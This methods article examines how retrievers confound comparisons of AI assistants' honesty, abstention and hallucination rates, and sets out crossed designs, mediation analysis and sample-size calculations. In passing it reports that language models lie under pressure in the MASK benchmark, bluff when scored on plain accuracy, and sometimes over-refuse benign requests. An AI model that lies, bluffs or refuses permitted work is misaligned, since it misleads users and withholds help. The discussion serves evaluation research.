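# Retrieval quality as a hidden confounder in evaluating assistant alignment

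## How an assistant with retrieval works and how it is scored

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets an AI assistant answer from documents as well as from what its language model learned in training. A search component called the retriever selects documents from a collection called the corpus, and software adds them to the model's input alongside the user's question. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (Oche, Folashade and colleagues, 2025) traces the method's formal introduction to 2020 and describes its spread into search engines, customer support chatbots and companies' internal question-answering tools. RAG is appealing partly because a company can update the corpus without retraining the model.

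The model is the language model that writes the answer. The system is what the user interacts with, which includes the model, its retriever, corpus, instructions and filters. An assistant's alignment is how well its behavior matches what users and developers should want from it. People who evaluate alignment usually look at honesty, helpfulness and refusal of harmful requests. They often want to judge the model, but they observe the whole system.

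### From question to answer

In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) compared two retrievers using the question "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?" The answer is the actor Paul Kaye. Before taking any questions, they split English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words and put the article's title at the start of each.

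When the question comes in, the retriever scores the passages for relevance and returns the k highest. Some systems then add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the list. Software joins the surviving passages to an instruction and the question. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the whole step as

$$r = G(i \oplus D_k \oplus q)$$

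where G is the model, i the instruction, D_k the k retrieved passages, q the question, r the response, and ⊕ the template that joins the parts. They set k to five. Without retrieval the formula shrinks to r = G(i′ ⊕ q), with a different instruction i′. Switching retrieval on therefore usually changes two things at once, the documents and the wording of the task.

The wording of the instructions matters when scoring abstention, which is declining to answer because the information is missing or unreliable. An and colleagues told their models to use only the documents in one condition and let them add their own knowledge in another. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, told the model to output NOT_FOUND if the answer was absent. An explicit instruction like this can raise the abstention rate even if the model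 and the passages stay the same.

Answers can also disappear before the search starts. Muthyam split the corpus into pieces of 80 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and discarded very short leftovers. This lost the answers to 23 of 500 test questions, compared with three when the pieces were 140 tokens long.

### Keyword search and embedding search

Keyword retrieval ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The standard method, BM25, adds up a score over the question's words t:

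$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here f(t,d) is the number of times the word occurs in passage d, |d| is the passage's length and avgdl is the average passage length in the corpus. The constant k₁ controls how soon repetition stops adding to the score, and b controls the penalty for long passages; Karpukhin and colleagues used 0.9 and 0.4. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is larger for rarer words. If "Thoros" occurred in 50 of the 21 million passages and "plays" in two million, the usual formula would give them IDFs of about 12.9 and 2.4. In a passage of average length, one "Thoros" would then add more to the score than any number of repetitions of "plays".

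Embedding retrieval, also called dense retrieval, compares texts by meaning. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each text into a list of numbers (768 in Karpukhin and colleagues' version). The retriever ranks passages by the dot product of the question's list with each passage's list. Training raises that product for questions and passages that belong together, so texts can match without sharing words. For example, the retriever can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage about the "villain" Sauron.

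On the Thoros question, BM25's top passage was about the episode "No One" and named Paul Kaye as the actor. The embedding retriever's top passage was a biography of Pål Sverre Hagen, a Norwegian actor who played Thor Heyerdahl in a film. It describes an actor and a role with a similar name but is irrelevant to the question. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that embeddings may lack the capacity to represent rare phrases. The embedding retriever did better on "What is the body of water between England and Ireland?", returning a passage about the Irish Sea, while BM25 returned one on British Cycling that repeats the words "England" and "Ireland".

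Which method does better on average depends on the corpus and on how people wrote the questions. Karpukhin and colleagues measured how often the top 20 passages contained the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, they did so for 78.4% of questions with embeddings and 59.1% with BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, 68.8% to 63.2%, because annotators wrote each question while looking at the passage and so reused its words. Encoders have improved since 2020, but keyword search still does better on some corpora. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) tested enterprise questions with precise terms and look-alike wrong documents. Systems that retrieved ten passages scored 82% to 83% with BM25 and 67% to 70% with embeddings.

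An average also hides differences between queries. In the code searches of *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), BM25 beat embeddings on roughly a fifth to a quarter of queries, and none of the predictors tested could identify which ones from the query alone. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for the retriever by subtracting a constant. *Hierarchical BM25* (2026) describes running both methods and merging the results as standard practice.

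### Recall@k

The usual measure of a retriever is recall@k, the share of the relevant passages that appear among the first k results, averaged over questions. If each question has one relevant passage, recall@k is simply the share of questions for which that passage makes the list. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) supplies the counts for BM25 on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.84 million passages. Out of 6,980 queries, 988 had no correct passage in the top 1,000. Treating each query as having one correct passage:

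$$\text{recall@1000}=\frac{6980-988}{6980}=\frac{5992}{6980}\approx 85.8\%$$

An assistant that reads five passages gets no benefit from one in 800th place, so the measure should count only as many top passages (k) as the assistant reads. Scores at k = 1 can be very low. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), BM25 put a correct passage first for 22.7% of questions on QASPER, one of the paper's two test sets.

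Two similar measures are easy to confuse with recall. Top-k accuracy, which Karpukhin and colleagues used, counts a retrieval as successful if any of the k passages contains the answer. Muthyam's Hit@k requires a passage from the right source, because short answers such as "South" or "VH1" often appear in unrelated text.

A better retrieval score does not guarantee better answers. When Muthyam raised k from two to five, Hit@k rose from 72.6% to 83.4%, but the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 45.5% to 48.1% at k = 3 and then fell to 36.7% at k = 5. Overlong prompts may account for part of the drop, because the setup cut off inputs at 512 tokens. The model, FLAN-T5-base, is also small and old, and a current model might not show the drop. The retrieval score and the answer score should still be reported separately.

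### When the model runs the search

In the pipeline above, the system searches once, using the user's question as the query. Many assistants now have the retriever as a tool instead, and the model's output determines whether a search happens, what the query is and whether another search follows. Two models with the same retriever may therefore receive different passages for the same question and corpus, whereas a single fixed search would give them the same ones. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) tests BM25 and embedding retrievers as tools of this kind.

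Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience* that a model with a poor estimate of its own knowledge may call tools it does not need and ignore tools it does need. Users can also affect whether an assistant searches. Anthropic's instructions for its assistant Claude, for example, list web search and deep research among the features a person can turn on or off.

### Turning answers into scores

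For factual questions, evaluators usually sort the answers and count them. Jackson and colleagues put 6,000 questions to models in a closed-book condition, with no documents or tools, and graded each answer as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or an abstention (a). They report three numbers:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}\qquad \text{index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

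The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 39% accuracy against 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus. But it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which gives it an index of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 4.8 on the index, the best result at the time.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why plain accuracy encourages bluffing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with probability P of being right earns P points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever P is above zero. Jackson and colleagues' index takes a point off for a wrong answer, so a guess earns P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1 on average and is better than "I don't know" only when P is above one half. A useful passage raises P and a misleading one can lower it, so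 whether the assistant should guess depends on the documents it retrieves.

Calibration error measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The evaluator groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, so the gap is 15 points. It gives another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, so the gap is zero. The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points. A model can have a low calibration error and still get few answers right, so the figure is more informative when reported with accuracy.

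In a safety refusal, unlike an abstention, the assistant declines because the request is harmful. An and colleagues score safety as the percentage of unsafe responses to harmful questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports both the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of benign requests the model declined. Through the developer interface with no standing instructions, the harmless rate was 94.67% and the over-refusal rate was 0%. With the instructions used on the claude.ai website, the figures were 99.53% and 0.34%. Both tests used the same model, so the difference gives an idea of how much the parts around a model can change a safety score, although retrieval played no part in it.

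Helpfulness has no single measure. Question-answering studies use exact match, or F1, which gives partial credit for words that overlap with the reference answer. For open-ended requests, people rate responses on a scale or pick the better of two.

An LLM judge, a language model that labels or rates the answers, now does much of this work because human labelling is slow and expensive. Jackson and colleagues chose their judge by comparing several candidates with human graders. Judges still make mistakes. In Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), *The MASK Benchmark*, the automated verdict on lying agreed with manual labels in 86.4% of 150 checked cases. An and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2, a safety judge trained mainly on responses, was less reliable on documents, so they added a second judge for those. An evaluator who compares retrieval conditions should check the judge in each one,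 because a difference in the judge's error rate can look like a change in the assistant's behaviour.

### Honesty, accuracy and faithfulness

An answer is accurate if it is true, and faithful if the retrieved documents support it. An assistant is honest if it doesn't assert things it has no good grounds to believe. The percentage of correct answers mixes all three with how much the assistant knows.

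Ren and colleagues built MASK to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They first put a model under pressure to assert something false, for instance by asking for a press statement. Then they ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms, and treat a consistent answer as its belief. A statement that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, whether or not the belief is true. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Similarly, in recent results, Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, came second among Anthropic's models on closed-book facts but had a lower MASK honesty rate than other recent Claude models.

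MASK does not transfer directly to an assistant with retrieval. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that present new evidence, because evidence might change the belief they were trying to hold fixed, and a retriever presents new evidence. An evaluator would have to establish the model's belief with the same passages in the input. MASK also leaves bluffing mostly uncounted, since a model with no consistent belief cannot contradict one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. Evaluators can still observe the model's grounds, which are the documents in its input and its record on the same question without them.

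The Thoros question shows how the properties separate. The second row supposes an error in the corpus.

| Passage in the input | Answer | Accurate | Faithful | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode article naming Paul Kaye | Paul Kaye | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty article naming Richard Dormer | Richard Dormer | No | Yes | Yes, without reason to doubt the article |
| Biography of Pål Sverre Hagen | Paul Kaye | Yes | No | Only if the model reliably gives this answer closed-book |
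| Biography of Pål Sverre Hagen | Pål Sverre Hagen | No | No | No |
| Biography of Pål Sverre Hagen | The documents do not name the actor | No answer given | Yes | Yes |

A team that tests a model with BM25 will probably record the first row. A team that tests the same model with the embedding retriever may record a correct answer from memory, a bluff or an abstention. Both teams will attribute the result to the model. Published figures have the same ambiguity. OpenAI reported that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's factual claims were incorrect with browsing enabled, while Anthropic's closed-book score comes from a test without search, and neither number can be converted into the other. Sometimes the test conditions are barely documented. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra gave "barely any details" on its internal hallucination test, not even the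 number of questions. When two models come with different retrievers, retrieval becomes a confounder, a factor whose effect readers mistake for a difference between the models.

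## Separating the model's contribution from the retriever's

An evaluator who has measured how often two assistants give wrong answers might want to conclude that one language model bluffs less than the other, that one product is more reliable, or that a company should replace its retriever. Each conclusion needs a different comparison. To compare the models, the evaluator changes only the model and keeps the retriever, corpus and instructions the same. To compare the products, the evaluator tests each model together with the rest of its system. To compare retrievers, the evaluator keeps the same model and changes how it gets its documents.

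The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation series, built this distinction into its contest for RAG systems. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) describes one task in which the organizers gave every team the same 100 search results for each of 301 queries, and another in which teams could retrieve whatever they liked from the corpus. Scores on the first task give some evidence of how well each team's software writes answers. Scores on the second measure whole systems, so a team can win with an ordinary model and an excellent retriever. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the next edition, which switched to queries several sentences long. That changes what a retriever has to find, so a team's scores from the two years are not directly comparable.

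A leaderboard can rank pairs of model and scaffold reliably but rank the underlying models less reliably. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and turns its output into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied 22 benchmarks for AI agents and estimated reliability as the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. A retriever is only one part of a scaffold, so these figures don't measure retrieval's own effect, but a leaderboard can likewise rank pairs of model and retriever more reliably than it ranks the models.

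### The wrong-answer rate as a mixture

For any question, the retrieved context either contains enough information to answer it or doesn't. (Deciding which is a measurement problem in its own right, and the next section deals with it.) Let s be the share of questions with sufficient context, w₁ the wrong-answer rate on those questions, and w₀ the wrong-answer rate on the rest. A wrong answer must fall into one group or the other, so

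$$P(\text{wrong})=P(\text{wrong, sufficient})+P(\text{wrong, insufficient})=s\,w_1+(1-s)\,w_0$$

Abstentions don't count as wrong here, so P(wrong) isn't one minus accuracy. The rate w₀ is the most informative of the three about honesty, because without good documents the model has to abstain, rely on memory or bluff. But w₀ also depends on the model's knowledge, since a model that knows more will get more of these questions right.

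Results from von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, show what the split can reveal. They tested three models with three retrievers on three datasets and recorded whether retrieval succeeded, whether the model abstained and whether its answer was correct. On Natural Questions with the embedding retriever, Apertus 8B answered 23.9% of questions correctly and Qwen3.5 9B 24.3%. Retrieval succeeded for 34.7% of questions. Their conditional rates give w₁ ≈ 59% and w₀ ≈ 81% for Apertus, and w₁ ≈ 48% and w₀ ≈ 36% for Qwen. The mixture is then

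$$0.347\times 59\%+0.653\times 81\%\approx 73\%\qquad 0.347\times 48\%+0.653\times 36\%\approx 40\%$$

The two models had practically the same accuracy, but their wrong-answer rates differed by 33 points, mostly because Qwen abstained on about half of the questions where retrieval failed and Apertus abstained on 4%. The absolute wrong-answer rates are inflated because the scoring required an exact match with the reference, including articles and capital letters. The same rule applied to both models, but it penalizes a model more if its correct answers are often worded differently from the reference.

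The formula is an accounting identity, so it always holds. But using it to predict what a new retriever would do assumes that w₁ and w₀ stay the same when s changes, and often they don't. In the same data, Qwen's w₀ was about 32% with BM25 and 41% with a hybrid of BM25 and embeddings. The hybrid retriever failed on fewer questions, so those may have been harder, and the passages it returned for them may also have looked more convincing. The drop in exact matches that Muthyam reported at five passages suggests that w₁ can change too.

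### A bundled comparison that reverses the result

This invented example keeps w₁ and w₀ fixed for simplicity. Model A gives a wrong answer to 5% of questions when its context is sufficient and 10% when it isn't. For Model B, the rates are 4% and 40%, respectively. A weak retriever finds sufficient context for half of the questions and a strong one for 95%.

| | Weak retriever (s = 0.5) | Strong retriever (s = 0.95) |
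|---|---|---|
| Model A (w₁ = 5%, w₀ = 10%) | 7.5% wrong | 5.25% wrong |
| Model B (w₁ = 4%, w₀ = 40%) | 22% wrong | 5.8% wrong |

Model A has the lower wrong-answer rate in both columns. Suppose A's developer ships it with the weak retriever and B's developer uses the strong one. A test of the two products gives wrong-answer rates of 7.5% for A and 5.8% for B, so B looks more honest even though A does better when both models use the same retriever.

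Retrieval is a confounder in this comparison because it differs between the models and also affects the score. A larger test wouldn't help. With about 3,400 questions per product, the 1.7-point difference would usually be statistically significant, and the evaluator would be more confident in the wrong conclusion about the models. Statistical adjustment can't help either if each model appears with only one retriever, because the model and the retriever never change separately in the data. Hardy and colleagues make the same point about leaderboards with gaps, where a statistical model can still estimate such a contrast, but the estimate comes from the statistical model's assumptions.

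B's product does give fewer wrong answers, and a customer choosing between the two products as they stand should prefer it, because the retriever is part of what they are buying. But the same figures don't show which model is safer to build on.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) describes the same problem for agents, where each team measures its model with its own best scaffold. Starace ran five models through three scaffolds on the same questions. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points.

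Kale (2025) offers a comparable case for web search in *Look It Up*, which asked four models 288 questions whose answers had changed since their training. With each provider's built-in search, GPT-5 scored 71.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 60.8%, a gap of 10.6 points. When Kale's own software ran a Google search and passed a summary of the top two results to the model, the scores were 90.9% and 85.3%, a gap of 5.6 points. Each score has a margin of error of five to seven points, which is too wide to establish that the gap shrank at all. Even if it did, the built-in search tools may not be the cause, because Kale's software also took away the models' choice of query. Kale therefore treats the differences under built-in search as differences between systems.

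### When the model affects what the retriever finds

In the invented example, the developers chose the retrievers. An assistant that writes its own search queries also affects s, even if every model uses the same search engine and corpus. Retrieval is then a mediator, a step through which the choice of model affects the answer. Kale had annotators examine wrong answers that followed a search. On the questions about recent changes, they attributed 39% to 47% of each model's errors to a badly written query.

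Causal mediation analysis divides a model's total effect into a direct part and an indirect part. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) uses this method to study how such models draw on memory and on retrieved text. To apply it to two assistants, write Y(m, d) for the wrong-answer rate when model m answers from documents d, and D(m) for the documents that m's own queries fetch. Then, going from A to B:

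$$\text{total}=Y(B,D(B))-Y(A,D(A))$$
$$\text{direct}=Y(B,D(A))-Y(A,D(A))\qquad \text{indirect}=Y(A,D(B))-Y(A,D(A))$$

An evaluator can estimate all of these by saving the documents each model fetched and giving them to the other model. For models A and B from the example, suppose that A's queries find sufficient context for 80% of questions and B's for 60%. A is wrong 6% of the time and B 18.4%, so the total effect is 12.4 points. B is wrong 11.2% of the time with A's documents, which is 5.2 points more than A, and this is the direct effect. A is wrong 7% of the time with B's documents, which is one point more than with its own, and this is the indirect effect. The remaining 6.2 points arise only because B both finds worse documents and copes worse with them.

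The total effect is relevant to deciding whether to put B into a product that lets the model search, while the direct effect shows whether B bluffs more on the same evidence. A common error is to take data collected to measure the total effect, control for the number of searches or the quality of the results in a regression, and call what is left the model's effect. This removes some of the effect of the model's own searching. It can also introduce bias if something else, such as the question's difficulty, affects both the search and the answer.

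### When retrieval matters more for some models

Going from the weak retriever to the strong one lowers A's wrong-answer rate by 2.25 points and B's by 16.2. Retrieval is an effect modifier here, meaning that the difference between the models depends on the retriever. The size of the dependence is called the interaction, and it can be calculated from either direction:

$$(22-7.5)-(5.8-5.25)=14.5-0.55=13.95\ \text{points}$$

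It follows that no single number describes how much worse B is. In percentage points, the gap between the models at a given s is

$$s(4-5)+(1-s)(40-10)=30-31s$$

which falls as retrieval improves and reaches zero at s ≈ 0.968. With a better retriever than that, B would have the lower wrong-answer rate even in a fair comparison, although it would still bluff four times as often whenever the documents fell short.

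*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B predicted a language model's benchmark score from a written description of the test. Both searched the same collection of research papers with the same retriever. Search reduced GPT-5's average error from 14.7 to 14.0 points but increased Qwen3-32B's from 19.6 to 20.8. GPT-5 also searched much more often, 3.06 times on average against 0.89, so the difference reflects both how well each model used documents and how it searched for them.

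The interaction also occurs within a single set of questions. *One Size Does Not Fit All!* (Anand, Santra and colleagues, 2026) combined four retrieval methods with three levels of reasoning effort on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. One question asked for the nationality of the actress who plays the fictional character Belle Gold. Embedding retrieval with high reasoning effort produced the right answer, but the more elaborate retrieval methods failed at every level of effort. A retriever that is stronger on average may therefore be weaker on some of a test's questions.

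Interactions can also be small. Starace cites Ndzomga (2026), who found that scaffolds changed scores on eight agent benchmarks but left the models' ranking fairly stable, and Gringras (2026), who found that scaffolds had only small effects on safety scores once the test format was held constant. Neither study isolates retrieval, but both are a reason to measure the interaction before assuming it is large.

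### Scoring only some of the questions

Evaluators often exclude questions from a score, such as those the assistant declined to answer or those for which the retriever found nothing useful. If the reasons for exclusion differ between models, the models' scores cover different questions, which is a form of selection bias.

In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real search logs. Qwen-Max, a model tested without retrieval, had the highest accuracy on the questions each system answered definitely, at 78.9%. But it was uncertain about 57.3% of the questions and answered only 33.7% of the full set correctly, the lowest share of the nine. Baidu's search engine was right on 75.2% of the questions it answered definitely and 71.8% overall. Neither of Qwen-Max's accuracy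 figures proves that it is better or worse than the other systems, since a user may want a cautious system, but the 78.9% covers a smaller and probably easier set of questions. Sogou's scores also cover only part of the full set, the 8,454 questions for which its AI summaries appeared.

Grouping results by what the model chose to do has a similar effect. On Kale's questions about older facts, GPT-5-mini was right 94.3% of the time when it didn't search, 85.7% when it searched once and 65.2% when it searched twice. A simpler explanation is that the model searched more when the question was harder for it, though Kale takes the pattern as a sign that unnecessary searching can harm performance. The paper's comparison of the same questions with and without search supports the simpler explanation. Among the 607 questions for which GPT-5-mini chose to search, search corrected 246 wrong answers and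 made 26 right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 40% to 76%.

Scoring only successful retrievals compares models fairly if a fixed retriever gave them all the same documents, but it estimates only w₁. If the models wrote their own queries, each is scored on its own set of successes. The evaluator can instead score only the questions that every model completed under every condition, as Starace did in one of three analyses. This set may be small and easy, so the evaluator should report its size next to the scores on all questions.

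### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every model answers every question with every retriever. In the invented example, the evaluator would fill in all four cells of the table above instead of only the two that represent the products. The evaluator can then compare models within each column and retrievers within each row, and calculate the interaction between model and retriever.

Varying one component at a time takes fewer runs than testing every combination, but it doesn't show how the retriever and the model interact. In *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal*, Ke, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven retrieval models and six language models on software tasks, changing one stage at a time. They concluded that the retriever often matters more than the model. That holds for the combinations they tried, but the design can't show whether a different model would have gained as much from the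 better retriever.

Real retrievers mix good and bad results in unknown proportions, so the design should also include conditions in which the evaluator supplies the documents:

| Condition | Documents in the input | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | None | Shows what the model answers from memory |
| Random | Unrelated to the question | Shows the effect of having documents at all, compared with closed-book |
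| On-topic | Same subject, answer missing | Estimates w₀ when the documents look relevant |
| Oracle | Contain the answer | Estimates w₁ |
| Weak retriever | Whatever it returns | Shows the wrong-answer rate at a low s |
| Strong retriever | Whatever it returns | Shows the wrong-answer rate at a high s |

The closed-book condition matters because a model that already knows the answers can appear to be good at using search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) compared search agents on BrowseComp, an established benchmark, and on new questions chosen so that prior knowledge would not help. GLM 5.1 led the open models on BrowseComp with 68.0 points and scored 33.9 on the new questions. DeepSeek v3.2 was near the bottom on BrowseComp with 51.4 but beat GLM on the new questions with 37.6.

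The on-topic condition is usually the better guide to what happens when a good retriever fails, because such a retriever rarely returns documents on a completely different subject. A model that abstains when it gets random documents may still make up an answer when it gets on-topic ones. Oracle documents don't always produce the highest score. On a code-repair test, Ke and colleagues measured a functional correctness score of 70.0 with oracle context and 76.5 with ordinary BM25 results, so the oracle context was evidently not the most useful text for the task.

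Everything else should stay constant, including the number of documents, their length and order, the model's settings, and the judge. The instruction is the hardest to keep constant, since "answer from the documents" makes no sense when there are none. The random condition can use exactly the same instruction as the on-topic and oracle conditions. Small differences can enter even careful designs. Starace planned to give all scaffolds the same tools, but one kept its original web browser while the other two had a search tool, so comparisons with that scaffold also reflect the difference in tools.

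Testing two models under the six conditions above, with 300 questions run three times each, requires 10,800 answers. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) uses a similar design, with three models, several retrievers, and closed-book and oracle conditions. But crossing every component soon becomes impractical. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) considered eight design choices with two to five options each. Even two options each would give 256 combinations, and its factorial experiment had 167 runs. An evaluator interested in the model and the retriever can cross those two fully, fix the rest, and limit the conclusion to that setup.

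### Estimating the effects with a regression

A logistic regression uses all the answers from a crossed design at once. For model m, retriever or document condition r, question q and run k:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{wrong}_{mrqk})}{1-P(\text{wrong}_{mrqk})}=\beta_0+\alpha_m+\gamma_r+\delta_{mr}+u_q$$

The left side is the log-odds of a wrong answer. The model term α and the retriever term γ shift the odds, δ is their interaction, and u is the difficulty of each question, usually drawn from a normal distribution. Starace fitted a regression of this form with scaffolds in place of retrievers, and tested the interaction by comparing the fit with and without the δ terms.

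Ignoring question difficulty, the invented example gives these values, with model A and the weak retriever as the baseline:

$$\beta_0=-2.51\qquad \alpha_B=1.25\qquad \gamma_{\text{strong}}=-0.38\qquad \delta_{B,\text{strong}}=-1.14$$

The coefficient α for model B, 1.25, is its disadvantage with the baseline retriever. With the strong retriever the disadvantage is 1.25 − 1.14 ≈ 0.11. B's odds of a wrong answer are therefore about 3.5 times A's with the baseline retriever and 1.1 times A's with the strong one. If software output lists only "model B: 1.25", readers can easily mistake that number for B's overall disadvantage and get the wrong idea of how the models compare in a system with good retrieval.

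The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in log-odds or percentage points. Suppose a weaker retriever doubles one model's wrong-answer rate from 5% to 10% and another's from 10% to 20%. The second model's increase is twice as large in percentage points, but the changes in log-odds are 0.75 and 0.81, so there is almost no interaction on that scale. Users experience wrong answers rather than log-odds, so it makes sense to convert the regression's results into predicted wrong-answer rates for each combination of model and retriever and report the differences between those rates.

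With a fixed retriever, all models receive the same documents for a question, so one bad retrieval can affect all of them. A separate term for each pairing of question and retriever accounts for this and is often worth adding. Results also rise and fall together for questions that depend on the same document, so the evaluator should treat those questions as a cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered questions, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows how a regression with random terms generalizes them.

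### How many questions the test needs

The number of questions depends heavily on the retriever. For two models answering separate sets of questions, the usual approximation for the number per model is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

where p is each model's wrong-answer rate. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the test would detect a true difference of this size four times out of five. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers this kind of calculation. For the weak and strong retrievers respectively:

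$$\frac{7.84\times 0.2410}{0.145^2}\approx 90\qquad\qquad \frac{7.84\times 0.1044}{0.0055^2}\approx 27{,}000$$

The same method gives the numbers for the other comparisons in the example.

| Comparison | Wrong-answer rates, A and B | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient context only | 10% and 40% | 29 per model |
| Weak retriever | 7.5% and 22% | 90 per model |
| Strong retriever | 5.25% and 5.8% | 27,000 per model |
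| Sufficient context only | 5% and 4% | 6,700 per model |
| Interaction | Gaps of 14.5 and 0.55 points | 140 per model–retriever pair |

Good retrieval makes the difference between the models harder to detect because it leaves few questions on which they behave differently. With the strong retriever, 50 of 1,000 questions have insufficient context. On average, A gets five of those wrong and B gets 20 wrong. On the other 950, A gets 47.5 wrong and B gets 38 wrong. B's advantage on these questions offsets most of its disadvantage on the 50 with insufficient context, so the totals are 52.5 errors for A and 58 for B. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap 26 times smaller requires hundreds of times as many questions.

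An evaluator who tests only with an excellent retriever and a few hundred questions will therefore probably report no difference between A and B. That conclusion is nearly right for users of that system on that day. But s can fall when the corpus goes out of date or people start asking about new topics. If s fell from 0.95 to 0.8, A's wrong-answer rate would rise from 5.25% to 6% and B's from 5.8% to 11.2%.

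Deliberately supplying insufficient documents requires far fewer questions. About 29 per model would be enough to detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 40%, but the formula is rough with only three expected errors for model A, so a real test should use more. The result would estimate error rates for the documents the evaluator chose. Predicting a product's error rate would still require knowing how often its retriever fails and whether the supplied documents resemble what the retriever returns when it fails.

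### Pairing questions and repeating runs

The calculation above assumes that each model gets its own questions. In a crossed design they share them, and the evaluator can take the difference dᵢ between the two models' scores on each question. The standard error of the average difference, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* sets out, is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

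Questions that are hard for both models or easy for both contribute little to the sum, so the standard error shrinks when the models tend to fail on the same questions. If their errors with the strong retriever had a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator would need about 13,600 questions instead of 27,000. Even if A never failed on a question that B got right, the evaluator would still need about 1,400. Pairing is worth doing in every test because it takes no extra work, but a test with a retriever that rarely fails will still need many questions.

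Averaging repeated runs reduces a different source of error, the variation in a model's answers to the same question. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If model B, with the weak retriever and 500 questions, has a chance of a wrong answer of exactly 4% or 40% on each question, depending on the context, the standard error is 1.85 points with one run and 1.26 with three. More runs can't bring it below 0.80. Treating the 1,500 answers from three runs as independent would give 1.07, which is too small. *evalci* warns about this mistake, and Starace avoided it by keeping all three attempts at a question together when calculating margins of error.

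Evaluators should repeat whichever parts of the system their claim covers. Rerunning only the model on saved documents measures how much its answers vary when the evidence is fixed. If the claim concerns an assistant that writes its own queries, each run should include the search, since a different query may return different documents.

The number of retrievers limits the conclusion too. An evaluator who has tested A and B with two retrievers knows how they compare with those two, and may want to say which is better with retrievers in general. Adapting Hardy and colleagues' formula for scaffolds, with σ²_M for lasting differences between models, σ²_MR for the interaction of model and retriever, σ²_MQ for that of model and question, and σ²_e for the remaining variation, the reliability of a ranking of models is

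$$\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{MQ}}{n_Q}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{MR}}{n_R}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_Q\,n_R}}$$

where n_Q and n_R are the numbers of questions and retrievers. Adding questions does nothing to the σ²_MR term. If the interaction varies as much as the models themselves do, a test with one retriever can't exceed a reliability of 0.5 with any number of questions, while one with four retrievers could approach 0.8. In Hardy and colleagues' data on scaffolds, even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. An evaluator who already has several hundred questions and one retriever will often learn more about the models from a second retriever than from more questions.

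## Measuring what was retrieved before judging the answer

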